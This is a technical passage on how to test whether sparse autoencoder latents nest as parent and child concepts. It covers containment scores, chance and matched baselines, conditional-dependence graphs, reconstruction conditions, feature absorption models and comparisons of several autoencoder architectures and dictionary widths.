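Some high containment scores arise by chance. Suppose a child's long-run containment is 0.7 and it fires 20 times in the corpus, the minimum that Grandien and colleagues allowed. The chance that at least 18 of those firings fall inside the parent's set is about 3.5%, so about 35 of 1,000 such pairs would reach a threshold of 0.9. Measuring those 35 pairs again on held-out text corrects for this, because their average containment should fall back to about 0.7.

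Held-out data does not rule out associations that are real but unrelated to meaning. Latent 1343 would presumably still respond faintly to party names in the next million tokens, and latent 12257 would still fire on "some of". If the held-out text comes from the same collection, it also repeats the collection's peculiarities. A second corpus of a different kind is a stronger check, and would expose the weekday latents in the timetable example.

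The other way to avoid circularity is to score the pairs on something that wasn't used to choose them. Grandien and colleagues used an abstractness score, which measures how similar a latent's inputs are to one another, weighting each input by the latent's activation. They then calculated the fraction of pairs in which the child's inputs were more alike than the parent's, as they should be if the child is more specific. This fraction would be 0.5 for random pairs. It was 0.94 when they tested the measure on ImageNet, an image collection with a human-made hierarchy.

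One of their autoencoders, H-SAE, has a built-in hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each, so parents and children consistently fire together, but its abstractness score was close to zero. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that most strongly activated one of them had no visible theme. An evaluation based only on containment would have ranked this hierarchy among the best.

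### Comparison with latents that fire equally often

Lift compares a pair with a theoretical expectation, while a firing-rate-matched comparison uses other latents from the same dictionary. The researcher keeps the parent, draws perhaps 1,000 latents that fire about as often as the proposed child, and computes the parent's containment of each. If 600 of them also score above 0.9, the parent contains latents indiscriminately, and the proposed child's high score isn't unusual. The researcher can also keep the child and replace the parent with latents that fire about as often as the parent.

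Real latents are a better comparison than shuffled ones. Shuffling a parent's firings across the corpus gives an average containment equal to the parent's firing rate, which lift already accounts for. Real latents' firings cluster in certain documents and topics, so comparing against them shows how much nesting arises from clustering alone.

Each dictionary needs its own baseline. Grandien and colleagues measured the average similarity of randomly chosen latents as a baseline for sibling similarity. For autoencoders trained on the image model CLIP, it was 0.61 with TopK and 0.85 with H-SAE. A sibling similarity of 0.8 would be well above the random average for TopK but below it for H-SAE.

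Matched sets work well for identifying parents that contain many latents, such as the hypothetical one with 600 of 1,000, but they are much less useful for detecting a single odd pairing. If few unrelated latents nest in latent 1343, the party latent will stand out from the random set just as the Monday latent does.

### Conditional-dependence graphs

Two latents may fire together only because both depend on a third. If pictures of the moon and pictures of birds both tend to show open sky, a moon latent and a bird latent will be associated, but once we know whether the sky latent is active, the moon latent may add no information about the bird latent. Two latents are conditionally dependent if they still help to predict each other when all the other latents are known.

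*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) gives a way to estimate such relations among many variables. It predicts each variable from all the others, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. For latent $j$, with activation $a_j(x)$ on input $x$ and $n$ inputs, the coefficients $\beta_k$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big(a_j(x) - \sum_{k \neq j}\beta_k\, a_k(x)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k \neq j} |\beta_k|$$

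Each nonzero coefficient is a proposed link. The method recovers the true graph under certain conditions, one of which is that the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution. Latent activations don't follow this distribution because nearly all of them are zero, so the graph is only an approximation.

The post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* applies this procedure to a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 27B. For each latent, it selects a shortlist of others with correlated activations, then runs the regression and keeps a link only if each latent helps predict the other. It repeats this process on 30 random samples of web text. Each sample also has a null version, in which each latent's activations are shuffled separately to destroy all dependence between latents.

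| Link appears in at least | Links observed | Links expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 30 samples | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 |

A link found in a single run is almost worthless as evidence, because shuffled data produces nearly as many links as real data. Requiring a link to repeat at least once lowers the estimated share of false links from 96% to 3.5%. The 302 most stable links form some groups that are easy to interpret, such as one for possessive pronouns and another for "has been", and others that mix legal language, code and technical jargon.

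*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) applies a similar method to two corpora, general web text and a biology dataset. Some of the structure appeared in both corpora, the rest in only one. Neither raw correlations nor decoder-direction similarity explained the graphs well, so the regression seems to add information that these simpler measures lack.

For the nesting test, these graphs can remove pairs that a third latent explains, but they can also remove real parent-child pairs. When two latents are near-duplicates, the regression often keeps one and drops the other, so a real child may lose its link to its parent. The links have no direction, so the test still needs containment to determine which latent is the parent. The shuffled data contains no dependence, so exceeding the shuffled baseline shows only that some dependence exists, and a weekday latent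 and the latent for a missing space could easily do so.

### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues propose checking what the latents contribute to the reconstruction. If a child is a special case of its parent, adding the parent's decoder direction should help reconstruct the child's concept. On the word "Monday", for example, a latent for time words should supply part of what the model represents, and the Monday latent should supply the rest.

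To get a direction for the child's concept, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. The probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is $d^*$. With $d_c$ and $d_p$ as the decoder directions of child and parent, also of length 1, the reconstruction score is

$$S = \min\big(d^* \cdot d_c,\ \ d^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

Each product is a cosine, and the score is the smaller of the two, so it is high only when both latents align with the concept. If the two decoder directions are at right angles and contribute equally to the probe direction, both cosines are 0.71, the highest score possible for such a pair. If the probe direction matches the child's decoder exactly and the parent is unrelated, the cosines are 1 and 0, and the score is 0.

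The cosine between the two decoder directions is a poor guide to whether the concepts are related, because training discourages the child from repeating what the parent already adds. Among pairs with perfect containment, the average cosine was only 0.044 in a tree-structured autoencoder and 0.060 in a TopK one. The child's encoder direction can't replace the probe either. Cao and colleagues derive that in a trained pair it is approximately $d_c - (d_p \cdot d_c)\,d_p$, which is at right angles to the parent's decoder direction whether or not the two concepts are related.

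The condition separates the children of latent 1343 as hoped. The parent's decoder aligns closely with the probe directions for latents 7487 and 12625, but much less with the one for the party latent. For latent 3098, Cao and colleagues took the ten latents with the highest containment. The parent's decoder aligned so weakly with the probe directions for those ten latents that it ranked only within the top 20,000 of the dictionary's 24,576 latents.

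However, alignment can't replace containment. Latent 4002 fires on "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as number prefixes. Its decoder ranked second in alignment with the probe for the Monday latent, one place above that of latent 1343. Someone who used the reconstruction score alone would have chosen latent 4002 as the parent of the Monday latent.

The reconstruction error also explains why ordinary training allows unrelated pairs. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the parent's and child's cosines with $d^*$, and suppose that the decoder directions are orthogonal. At the optimal activations, the squared error in reconstructing the child's concept is about $1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2$. This is zero if the parent and child represent the concept equally ($S_p^2 = S_c^2 = 1/2$), but also if the child represents it alone ($S_p = 0$, $S_c = 1$) and the parent merely happens to be active. The tree-structured autoencoder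 adds a term for reconstruction without the children, so the total becomes about $2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$. The equal pair then has a loss of 0.5 and the unrelated pair a loss of 1. The loss is lower still if the parent alone represents the child's concept, but a parent with several different children can't do that for all of them.

### A test on 100 parents

Cao and colleagues then compared several kinds of autoencoder on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 latents and at four levels of sparsity. They drew 100 parents at random from the half of each autoencoder's latents that fire most often, since those are more likely to have children. They chose up to five children per parent using the on/off version of masked cosine similarity, which ranks candidates in the same order as containment. For tree-structured autoencoders, they also tried the children assigned during training, using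 the same number of children from each method.

They trained a probe for each child and ranked all latents in the dictionary by how well their decoders aligned with the probe. A pair passed if both parent and child were in the top five. This criterion is strict because a randomly chosen parent would be in the top five about once in 5,000 attempts.

Tree-structured autoencoders had a much higher pass rate than TopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit autoencoders. (Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time to fit the remaining error.) Within the tree-structured autoencoders, the assigned children did slightly better than those chosen by firing. Many of the pairs chosen by firing were incoherent. The tree-structured design's advantage is partly expected, since its loss rewards the property that the test measures. The low pass rates of the other autoencoders are more informative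 for the nesting test, because they concern pairs that a search by containment would return.

High containment still makes a real relationship more likely, even though it doesn't establish one. In a separate analysis of TopK autoencoders, Cao and colleagues ranked the 20 children with the highest containment for each of 100 random parents. At every level of sparsity, the pass rate was generally higher for children nearer the top of the ranking.

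The latents in a failed pair may still be related. If a dictionary has six near-copies of a parent, at least one of them must miss the top five. The probe may also rank some parents too low, because a linear classifier often gives little weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to its task. Latent 3098 lies along the direction that varies most, which may partly explain its poor ranking, although its lack of a readable meaning also suggests that it is unrelated to the latents it is paired with.

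Using the probe also assumes that a single direction represents the child's concept and that the child's firing set labels that concept correctly. Because the labels come from the child latent itself, if it doesn't fire on half the mentions of Monday, the probe learns to classify those mentions as not Monday. Using these labels also makes the child's own alignment easy to achieve, so the parent's alignment is the more demanding part of the test.

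The parent's alignment score also depends partly on which comparison tokens the researcher chose. A probe that separates Monday from all other tokens can use anything that time words have in common. If the comparison tokens were all time words, that shared component would no longer help, and the parent's alignment would probably fall.

The condition also depends partly on co-occurrence. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with fewer latents than the model has features merges components of features that tend to occur together. A parent's decoder can therefore contain part of a child's concept just because the two often occur together. Co-occurrence would then explain both the high reconstruction score and the high containment.

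Latents that represent a concept together may also pass. Latent 12257 and the "some of" latent are both active on "some of" and both add to the reconstruction, so a probe for "some of" could well align with both. The score would then correctly reflect that the two latents build the concept together, even though "some of" is not a kind of "one of". The same may be true of latents that each cover part of a continuous variable.

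## Why sparsity training makes a parent latent stop firing on its children

The nesting test can also produce false negatives, rejecting a child that is a real sub-concept of its parent. The main cause is absorption, in which the child's decoder takes over the parent's contribution and the parent stays off. This can lower containment for pairs the test should accept.

### The two-latent model

Chanin and colleagues derive absorption from a model with two features, such as "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". The network represents them as orthogonal unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$. Every input that contains $f_2$ also contains $f_1$, because "short" starts with S. Each input therefore contains both features ($f_1 + f_2$), only $f_1$, or neither.

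The autoencoder has a parent latent for $f_1$ and a child latent for $f_2$. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how far the child has absorbed the parent:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

With $\delta = 0$, each latent handles only its own feature. With a larger $\delta$, the parent responds less when $f_2$ is present, and the child's decoder adds some of $f_1$ to make up for it. On the input $f_1 + f_2$, without biases, the activations and the reconstruction are

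$$a_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2)\big) = 1 - \delta, \qquad a_c = f_2\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1$$

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. It is also exact on $f_1$ alone, where the parent's activation is 1 and the child's is 0. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't favour any value of $\delta$, but the L1 penalty does. On $f_1 + f_2$ the two activations add up to $2 - \delta$, so the cost falls from 2 without absorption to 1 with full absorption. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that only $f_1$ does, the average cost is

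$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

Increasing $\delta$ lowers this whenever the two features occur together at all.

The child's decoder in this model has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, while many autoencoders fix the length at 1. If the decoder is divided by its length, the child's activation must be multiplied by the same factor, so the sparsity penalty on $f_1 + f_2$ becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The penalty still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, but by less than it does without the rescaling.

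A TopK autoencoder limits how many latents fire. The parent and child both fire for every $\delta$ below 1, so the parent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent only at $\delta = 1$. Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in TopK autoencoders they trained on Llama 3.2 1B.

They also checked that training finds this solution. Their toy data contained four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, one that fired with probability 0.25 and three that each fired with probability 0.05. The autoencoder had four latents, and when the features fired independently, it recovered all four perfectly. They then made one of the rare features fire only when the common one did. The common feature's latent stayed off whenever the rare feature was present, and the decoder for the rare feature's latent combined both features' directions. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

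### Containment along the way

The table shows what a researcher would measure on the child's inputs as $\delta$ rises, first with the usual threshold of zero and then with a threshold of 0.2 for the parent.

| $\delta$ | Parent's activation | L1 cost | Containment, threshold 0 | Containment, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
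| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Containment stays at 1 here while the parent's activation shrinks and then drops to 0 in one step, so it isn't a gradual measure of absorption. With a positive threshold $t$, the drop comes earlier, at $\delta = 1 - t$. JumpReLU autoencoders have learned cut-offs, so the drop can come early even if the researcher's threshold is zero.

A fully absorbed child has a containment of 0 and a lift of 0, whereas unrelated latents should have a lift of about 1. A pair that fires together much less often than chance is therefore worth checking for absorption. But siblings such as commas and question marks also have a lift near 0, so we can't tell an absorbed child from a sibling using the counts.

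The step is less sharp when features vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues varied the common feature's magnitude, its latent still fired weakly alongside the child. With both features at strength 1, the child's activation was 1.27 and the parent's was 0.22. The parent's activation fell to 0.12 when the common feature's strength was 0.9, and to zero when it was 0.75. These values fit the two-latent model with $\delta \approx 0.78$ and decoders of length 1. Containment is then the share of the child's inputs on which the common feature is stronger than about 0.78, and that share could take almost any value.

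This can happen even when the child nests imperfectly. In another run, the rare feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time. The parent's activation was still only 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when the common feature occurred alone.

### The word "short" in Gemma

The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT".

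To show that latent 1085 had taken over the information about the first letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for "starts with S". The decoder of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Setting it to zero damaged the model's answer about the first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder before setting the latent to zero.

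Latent 1085 would fail the containment test as a child of latent 6510, even though it fires on "short", which starts with S. A search by decoder direction would probably miss the pair too, because the letter is a small part of what latent 1085 represents in Gemma. In the two-latent model, by contrast, a fully absorbed child's decoder has a cosine of 0.71 with its parent's.

This case was easy to diagnose because spelling determines the correct label for each input independently of any latent. Where such labels exist, a researcher can compute containment against the labelled inputs instead of the parent's firing set. For most concepts, the nearest substitute is a probe or a parent latent from a narrower dictionary, since that latent doesn't compete with the child for activation.

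Chanin and colleagues used the spelling labels to count cases of absorption across hundreds of autoencoders. For each letter, they first found the latents that work together as its classifier, so that a harmless split, such as separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L in one dictionary, didn't count as absorption. They then looked for tokens on which all these latents were off but the probe was right. They counted such a token as absorbed if one other latent had some alignment with the probe and a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. Every autoencoder they tested had some absorption. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out tokens on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. The method also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already copied the letter to a later token.

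### Dorrell's optimality condition

The two-latent model shows that absorption lowers the loss for one particular family of encoders and decoders. Dorrell reaches a more general result by asking what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve. In such a dictionary, no latent fires only while another is active. For a parent and a child with decoder directions at an angle $\theta_{pc}$, the condition is

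$$\max_{x:\; a_p(x) = 0}\ \frac{a_c(x)}{\bar{a}_c} \;\ge\; 1 - \cos\theta_{pc}$$

where $\bar{a}_c$ is the child's average activation over all inputs, including those where it is zero. The left side takes the inputs on which the parent is off and finds the child's strongest activation among them. If the child never fires there, the left side is 0. The right side is above 0 unless the two directions are identical. A perfectly nested pair therefore always breaks the condition, whatever the angle.

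Dorrell's example is a latent for dogs and a latent for labradors. All labradors are dogs, so the pair can't remain unchanged in an optimal dictionary. One alternative is to split "dog" into latents for separate breeds, which don't fire together. The other is absorption, in which the dog latent remains but fires only on dogs that have no latent of their own. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". Leaving labradors out of the dictionary isn't stable either. A related condition on the reconstruction error shows that the dog latent's direction would then shift to include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles in the network.

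Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the autoencoder's training data. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, giving 14 million ordered pairs, none of which broke the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, and again none broke the condition.

The dictionary can still have pairs with high containment, because the left side is a maximum and one token can be enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose a child fires on 325 tokens, which is 0.5% of the total. It fires at strength 10 on 324 of them, all with the parent on, and at strength 0.1 on the other, with the parent off. Its average activation is just under 0.05, so the single firing outside the parent's set gives a ratio just over 2. That satisfies the condition, since the right side can never exceed 2,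 yet the child's containment is 0.997. The test therefore rules out perfect nesting among fairly frequent latents but is little evidence about whether pairs reach the thresholds of 0.9 or 0.95 that researchers use.

The condition also assumes an L1 penalty and an encoder that always finds the best activations. TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, which may be why the perfectly contained pairs that Cao and colleagues found in them don't conflict with the condition.

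### Nesting that appears on other text

The same GPT-2 dictionary passed the test on English Wikipedia and two other large text collections, but Dorrell found nested pairs when running it on French, German or code. On French and German text, the parents were latents that normally respond to foreign words in English prose, such as "résumé" or "Le Monde Diplomatique". Their children were latents for English grammar, including one for "as" and "like".

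The word "as" is not a kind of foreign word, and on English text the grammar latents hardly overlap with their parent. One fired 2,129 times in the English sample, and its parent was off on 2,115 of those tokens, so its containment was about 0.007. Another fired 626 times, never with its parent. In French or German, almost every word is foreign to the dictionary. The parent fires so widely that it is active wherever the grammar latents fire, and containment rises to 1.

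Python code revealed another pair. The parent normally fires on stray spaces in prose, and the child on islands and beaches, such as Sapelo Island. They never fired together in the English sample. In code, the parent fired on indentation in general and the child only on nested indentation.

The number of nested pairs can change with the layer the activation vectors come from, even when the text is the same. Dorrell applied the layer-8 dictionary to the other layers without retraining it and found 146 nested pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. One parent accounted for 18 of the 22 pairs at layer 6. At layer 8, this parent fires on between 6% and 38% of tokens at each of the first 40 positions of a passage. At layer 6, it fires on all tokens at those positions, so latents that fire only early in a passage became its children.

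The natural corpus for the nesting test is therefore text like the autoencoder's training data, with activations taken from the layer it was trained on. Text unlike the training data can still expose spurious pairs, but nesting that appears only there shouldn't count as evidence for a pair.

### Six architectures compared

If sparsity training causes absorption, different training methods should produce different amounts of nesting. Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of autoencoder on the same images, with about 6,144 latents each, and built a hierarchy from the pairs with a containment of at least 0.9. Besides TopK, matching pursuit and H-SAE, they tested two Matryoshka designs. One nests groups of latents, as Bussmann and colleagues do. The other nests levels of sparsity, so that the 64 strongest latents have to reconstruct the image, and so do the 128 strongest, the 256 strongest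 and so on. The sixth method, EWG-SAE, divides the latents into separate groups with different sparsity weights. The results for the image model CLIP, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Autoencoder | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Children per parent | Jaccard overlap between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 | 0.024 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 15.8 | 0.008 |
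| Matryoshka, nested groups | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 | 0.320 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| H-SAE (built-in hierarchy) | 6,137 | 361 | 16.0 | 0.000 |

The plain TopK autoencoder did better than one might expect. About a third of its latents entered the hierarchy, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were clearly similar. But parents often fired with no active child, and the activation strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. EWG-SAE was no better than TopK and often slightly worse. Nested groups reduced absorption, but the latents became so abstract that children were hardly more specific than their parents.

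Among methods without a built-in hierarchy, nested sparsity gave the largest and deepest one, and parents and children fired together more often. This is probably because the larger budgets leave room for a parent to stay on beside its child. However, about 1,700 latents had a Jaccard overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling, so many could be near-duplicates rather than separate sub-concepts, which would explain some of the hierarchy's growth.

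The hierarchy can't show how many real children absorption had already hidden, because it includes only pairs with high containment, though it can show soft absorption, in which the parent still fires but more weakly. The average conditional correlation was above zero for every method, but each method had many parents with a negative correlation. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the Matryoshka designs reduce full absorption but are still susceptible to soft absorption.

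The two-latent model reproduces soft absorption if the child's feature varies in strength. On the input $f_1 + s f_2$, the child's activation is $s$ and the parent's is $1 - \delta s$, and the reconstruction is exact as long as $\delta s$ is at most 1. With $\delta = 0.5$ and strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the parent's activations are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Containment is 1, but the conditional correlation is −1. The model also suggests why soft absorption occurs in TopK autoencoders. They have no L1 penalty to push $\delta$ up, but nothing pushes it back to 0 either, because reconstruction is exact and two latents fire for every $\delta$ below 1.

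Matching pursuit, which selects each latent to fit what the earlier ones left over, is the extreme case. Suppose the input is $f_1 + f_2$ and the dictionary has a parent latent for $f_1$ and a child latent for the combination of both. The child's inner product with the input is 1.41, compared with 1 for the parent, so matching pursuit selects the child first. The child accounts for the whole input, so the parent stays off.

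The empty hierarchy therefore reflects the encoding procedure and is not evidence that CLIP lacks broader and narrower concepts. Matching pursuit also had the best reconstruction of the six, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for TopK. When Grandien and colleagues instead selected pairs by masked cosine similarity, they got a graph of about 500 latents, but average containment was 0.12 and the children were almost never more specific than their parents. On Gemma 4, two of the three runs produced a hierarchy, with a single parent in each.

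Results were otherwise similar for the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and for Gemma 4, so the training method seems to matter more than the underlying model. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent hierarchies may be more useful than a sparser one without them.

### When the children disappear into the parent

Sparsity can also favour the opposite outcome, in which the parent survives and the children don't. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also calls this absorption, but it differs from the kind Chanin and colleagues describe. The paper's model represents each child as the parent direction $v$ plus a part of its own, $\alpha r_i$, where $v$ and all the $r_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The loss adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each latent that fires, instead of an L1 penalty.

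If $k$ children are active at once, a dictionary of child latents reconstructs the input exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$, but it misses all $k$ individual parts, so the squared error is $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is at least as cheap when $\lambda$ reaches the boundary

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children, 0.33 for four, and close to 0.25 for many. For $k = 1$ there is no boundary, because using the single child latent always gives a lower loss than using the parent. Mutually exclusive categories, such as punctuation marks counted by token, therefore don't merge in this way. Sub-concepts that often occur together can merge, which would leave no child latents for the nesting test to examine.

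The boundary matched simulated data within 15% in all 30 settings, but this is a weak test because the simulation compared the same two quantities used to derive the formula. Trained TopK autoencoders are a more informative test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's individual parts.

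For real data, the researchers used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each family, they measured how much better the dictionary's decoder directions matched the parent than the children on average. The theory predicts a larger gap for families with a lower boundary. On families set aside for testing, the correlation was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, after controlling for family size.

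They then tested whether the correlation depended on the real families. In each of 500 repetitions, they replaced the children with children from other families, keeping the number of children the same where possible. None of the shuffled versions gave a correlation as strong as the real one. A different statistic at layer 11 did no better with the real families than with many of the shuffled ones, which shows that a measure can fail this control. However, they didn't match the substitutes for word frequency or spelling similarity.

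The family-level measure calls for some caution because the researchers developed it after their preregistered measure failed. That earlier measure, based on single words, gave a correlation of +0.41, when they had required −0.6 or lower. They traced the failure to family size and settled on the new measure's definition before looking at the test families. Adding the parent's direction to the model's activations changed the model's output exactly as much as adding the children's, so the experiment doesn't show that the parent latent has a distinct role.

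The randomized siblings would be useful for the nesting test even if the boundary turned out to be wrong. A researcher can keep a parent, replace its proposed children with equally frequent children of other parents, and recompute containment and union coverage. This complements the firing-rate-matched comparison, which draws from all latents, because it draws only from latents that already nest under another parent.

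### Architectures that enforce nesting

Several groups have tried to prevent absorption by building the hierarchy into the autoencoder. In the tree-structured autoencoder of Cao and colleagues, full absorption is impossible because a child can't fire while its assigned parent is off. Soft absorption is still possible, but the loss term for reconstruction without the children discourages it. In the two-latent model, the parent alone reconstructs the input $f_1 + f_2$ as $(1-\delta)f_1$, which leaves a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. This error increases with the amount of absorption $\delta$, a penalty that ordinary training lacks.

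The assignment of children to parents also matters, because it depends on loss and not directly on meaning. During training, the algorithm takes children that haven't fired for 10 million tokens and gives them to the parents with the largest accumulated loss per child. A parent accumulates loss by firing often or by reconstructing badly.

HSAE, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses softer pressure. An extra term in the loss penalizes the difference between what a parent adds to the reconstruction and what its children add together:

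$$\Big\lVert\, a_p(x)\, d_p - \sum_{c} a_c(x)\, d_c \,\Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions. Training also replaces a random 5% of the parents' contributions with those of their children, and it reassigns the children every 5,000 steps. A child can fire without its parent, but the extra term penalizes this, as it does a parent that fires without any children. The loss therefore rewards both high containment and high union coverage. Luo and colleagues report that HSAE scores better on both measures than separately trained dictionaries do. This result shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence about the language model.

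H-SAE, a different design despite the similar name, goes furthest in enforcing nesting. In the version that Grandien and colleagues tested, 32 of the 361 parents fire on each image, and each of them activates exactly one of its 16 children. Containment, union coverage and multiplicity are therefore all close to 1, so the children would count as a partition by every measure of firing sets. Their meanings don't match this structure, as the latent for kitchens and living rooms showed. Across the whole dictionary, the images that activate a latent were about as similar to one another as randomly chosen images. Grandien and colleagues attribute the failure more to the quality of the child latents than to the hierarchy itself.

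Enforced hierarchies can still be useful, but the evidence for them has to come from something the design doesn't force. For a tree-structured autoencoder, one candidate is the child's activation before the switch is applied. If the child's encoder rarely responds when the parent is off, the switch changes little, and at least part of the nesting comes from the encoder itself. This check is imperfect because the loss never corrects the child's encoder on inputs where the switch silences it.

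## How nesting changes with dictionary width and sparsity

A parent latent's activation set can contain its children's activation sets at one dictionary width, not contain them at the next, and contain them again at a larger one. Peng and colleagues found this for latents that respond to words starting with "a". Width is only part of the cause, because Peng and colleagues also let more latents fire in the wider dictionaries.

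### The letter "a" at three widths

Peng and colleagues embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages using two models, gemini-embedding-2, whose vectors have 3,072 entries, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, whose vectors have 4,096. Each vector represents a whole text rather than a token. For each model, they trained a TopK autoencoder at every power of two from 512 to 131,072 latents. They set k, the number of latents that can fire on an input, to 32 for widths up to 4,096, to 64 for the next three widths and to 128 for the largest two.

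To look for prefixes, they embedded 200,000 common English words one at a time. For each one- or two-letter prefix, they used half the words to find the latent and activation threshold that identified it best. On the other half, they measured recall, the share of words with a given prefix on which the latent fires. The table gives the results for four prefixes in the Gemini dictionaries, with the number of test words in brackets.

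| Width | Latent for | "ah" (70) | "ab" (339) | "ap" (292) | "as" (456) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | a | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.877 | 0.993 |
| 2,048 | a | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.388 |
| 2,048 | ab | 0.000 | 0.873 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 2,048 | ap | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.887 | 0.000 |
| 2,048 | as | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.783 |
| 131,072 | a | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.980 |
| 131,072 | ah | 0.871 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
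| 131,072 | ab | 0.000 | 0.749 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 131,072 | ap | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.798 | 0.000 |
| 131,072 | as | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.765 |

At a width of 512, one latent fires on nearly all the words. At 2,048, the best latent for "a" still fires on every "ah" word but on fewer than 40% of the others, which now have their own latents. At 131,072, the dictionary again has a latent for "a" that fires on nearly all the words, along with the narrower latents.

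Recall describes one latent at a time, so it doesn't give containment directly, but it does limit what containment can be. At 131,072, the "ab" latent fires on 254 test words, and the "a" latent misses 17 of the 339 "ab" words. Even if all 17 were words on which the "ab" latent fires, the two would share 237 words, so containment is at least 0.93. At 2,048, the "ab" latent fires on 297 words, and the "a" latent can share at most 81 of them, so containment is at most 0.27. The same arithmetic gives these ranges for the other pairs, counting only words with the four prefixes:

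| Parent's width | Children's width | Containment of "ab" | "ap" | "as" | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2,048 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.78–0.83 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.12–0.27 | 0.25–0.38 | 0.22–0.50 | 0.43–0.84 |
| 131,072 | 131,072 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.77–0.81 |

The nesting result therefore depends on which dictionary the parent comes from. The three children at 2,048 nest well in the broad latent from the narrower dictionary, with only "ap" possibly falling below 0.9, but all three fail the test against the "a" latent in their own dictionary. Multiplicity is close to 1 in every row because the children almost never fire on each other's words.

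The failure at 2,048 looks like incomplete absorption. Of the 339 "ab" words, the "a" latent fires on 80 and the "ab" latent on 296, so both fire on at least 37. Peng and colleagues chose the thresholds to identify prefixes, so a faintly active parent counts as off. A threshold of zero might give higher containment.

### Why the parent might come back

Peng and colleagues call this pattern mesoscale feature splitting, meaning that the parent disappears only at intermediate widths. They assume that the model builds every vector from a fixed list of "atomic" features, with at most K active at once. A latent in a small dictionary may mix several atomic features into one direction, a mixture they call a molecule.

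Their example has three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog", and each input contains "pet" and either "cat" or "dog". With one latent for these features, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and the latent fires on every pet. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". The reconstruction is then exact and needs only one latent per input, but no latent fires on all pets. With three latents, the dictionary can represent each feature separately.

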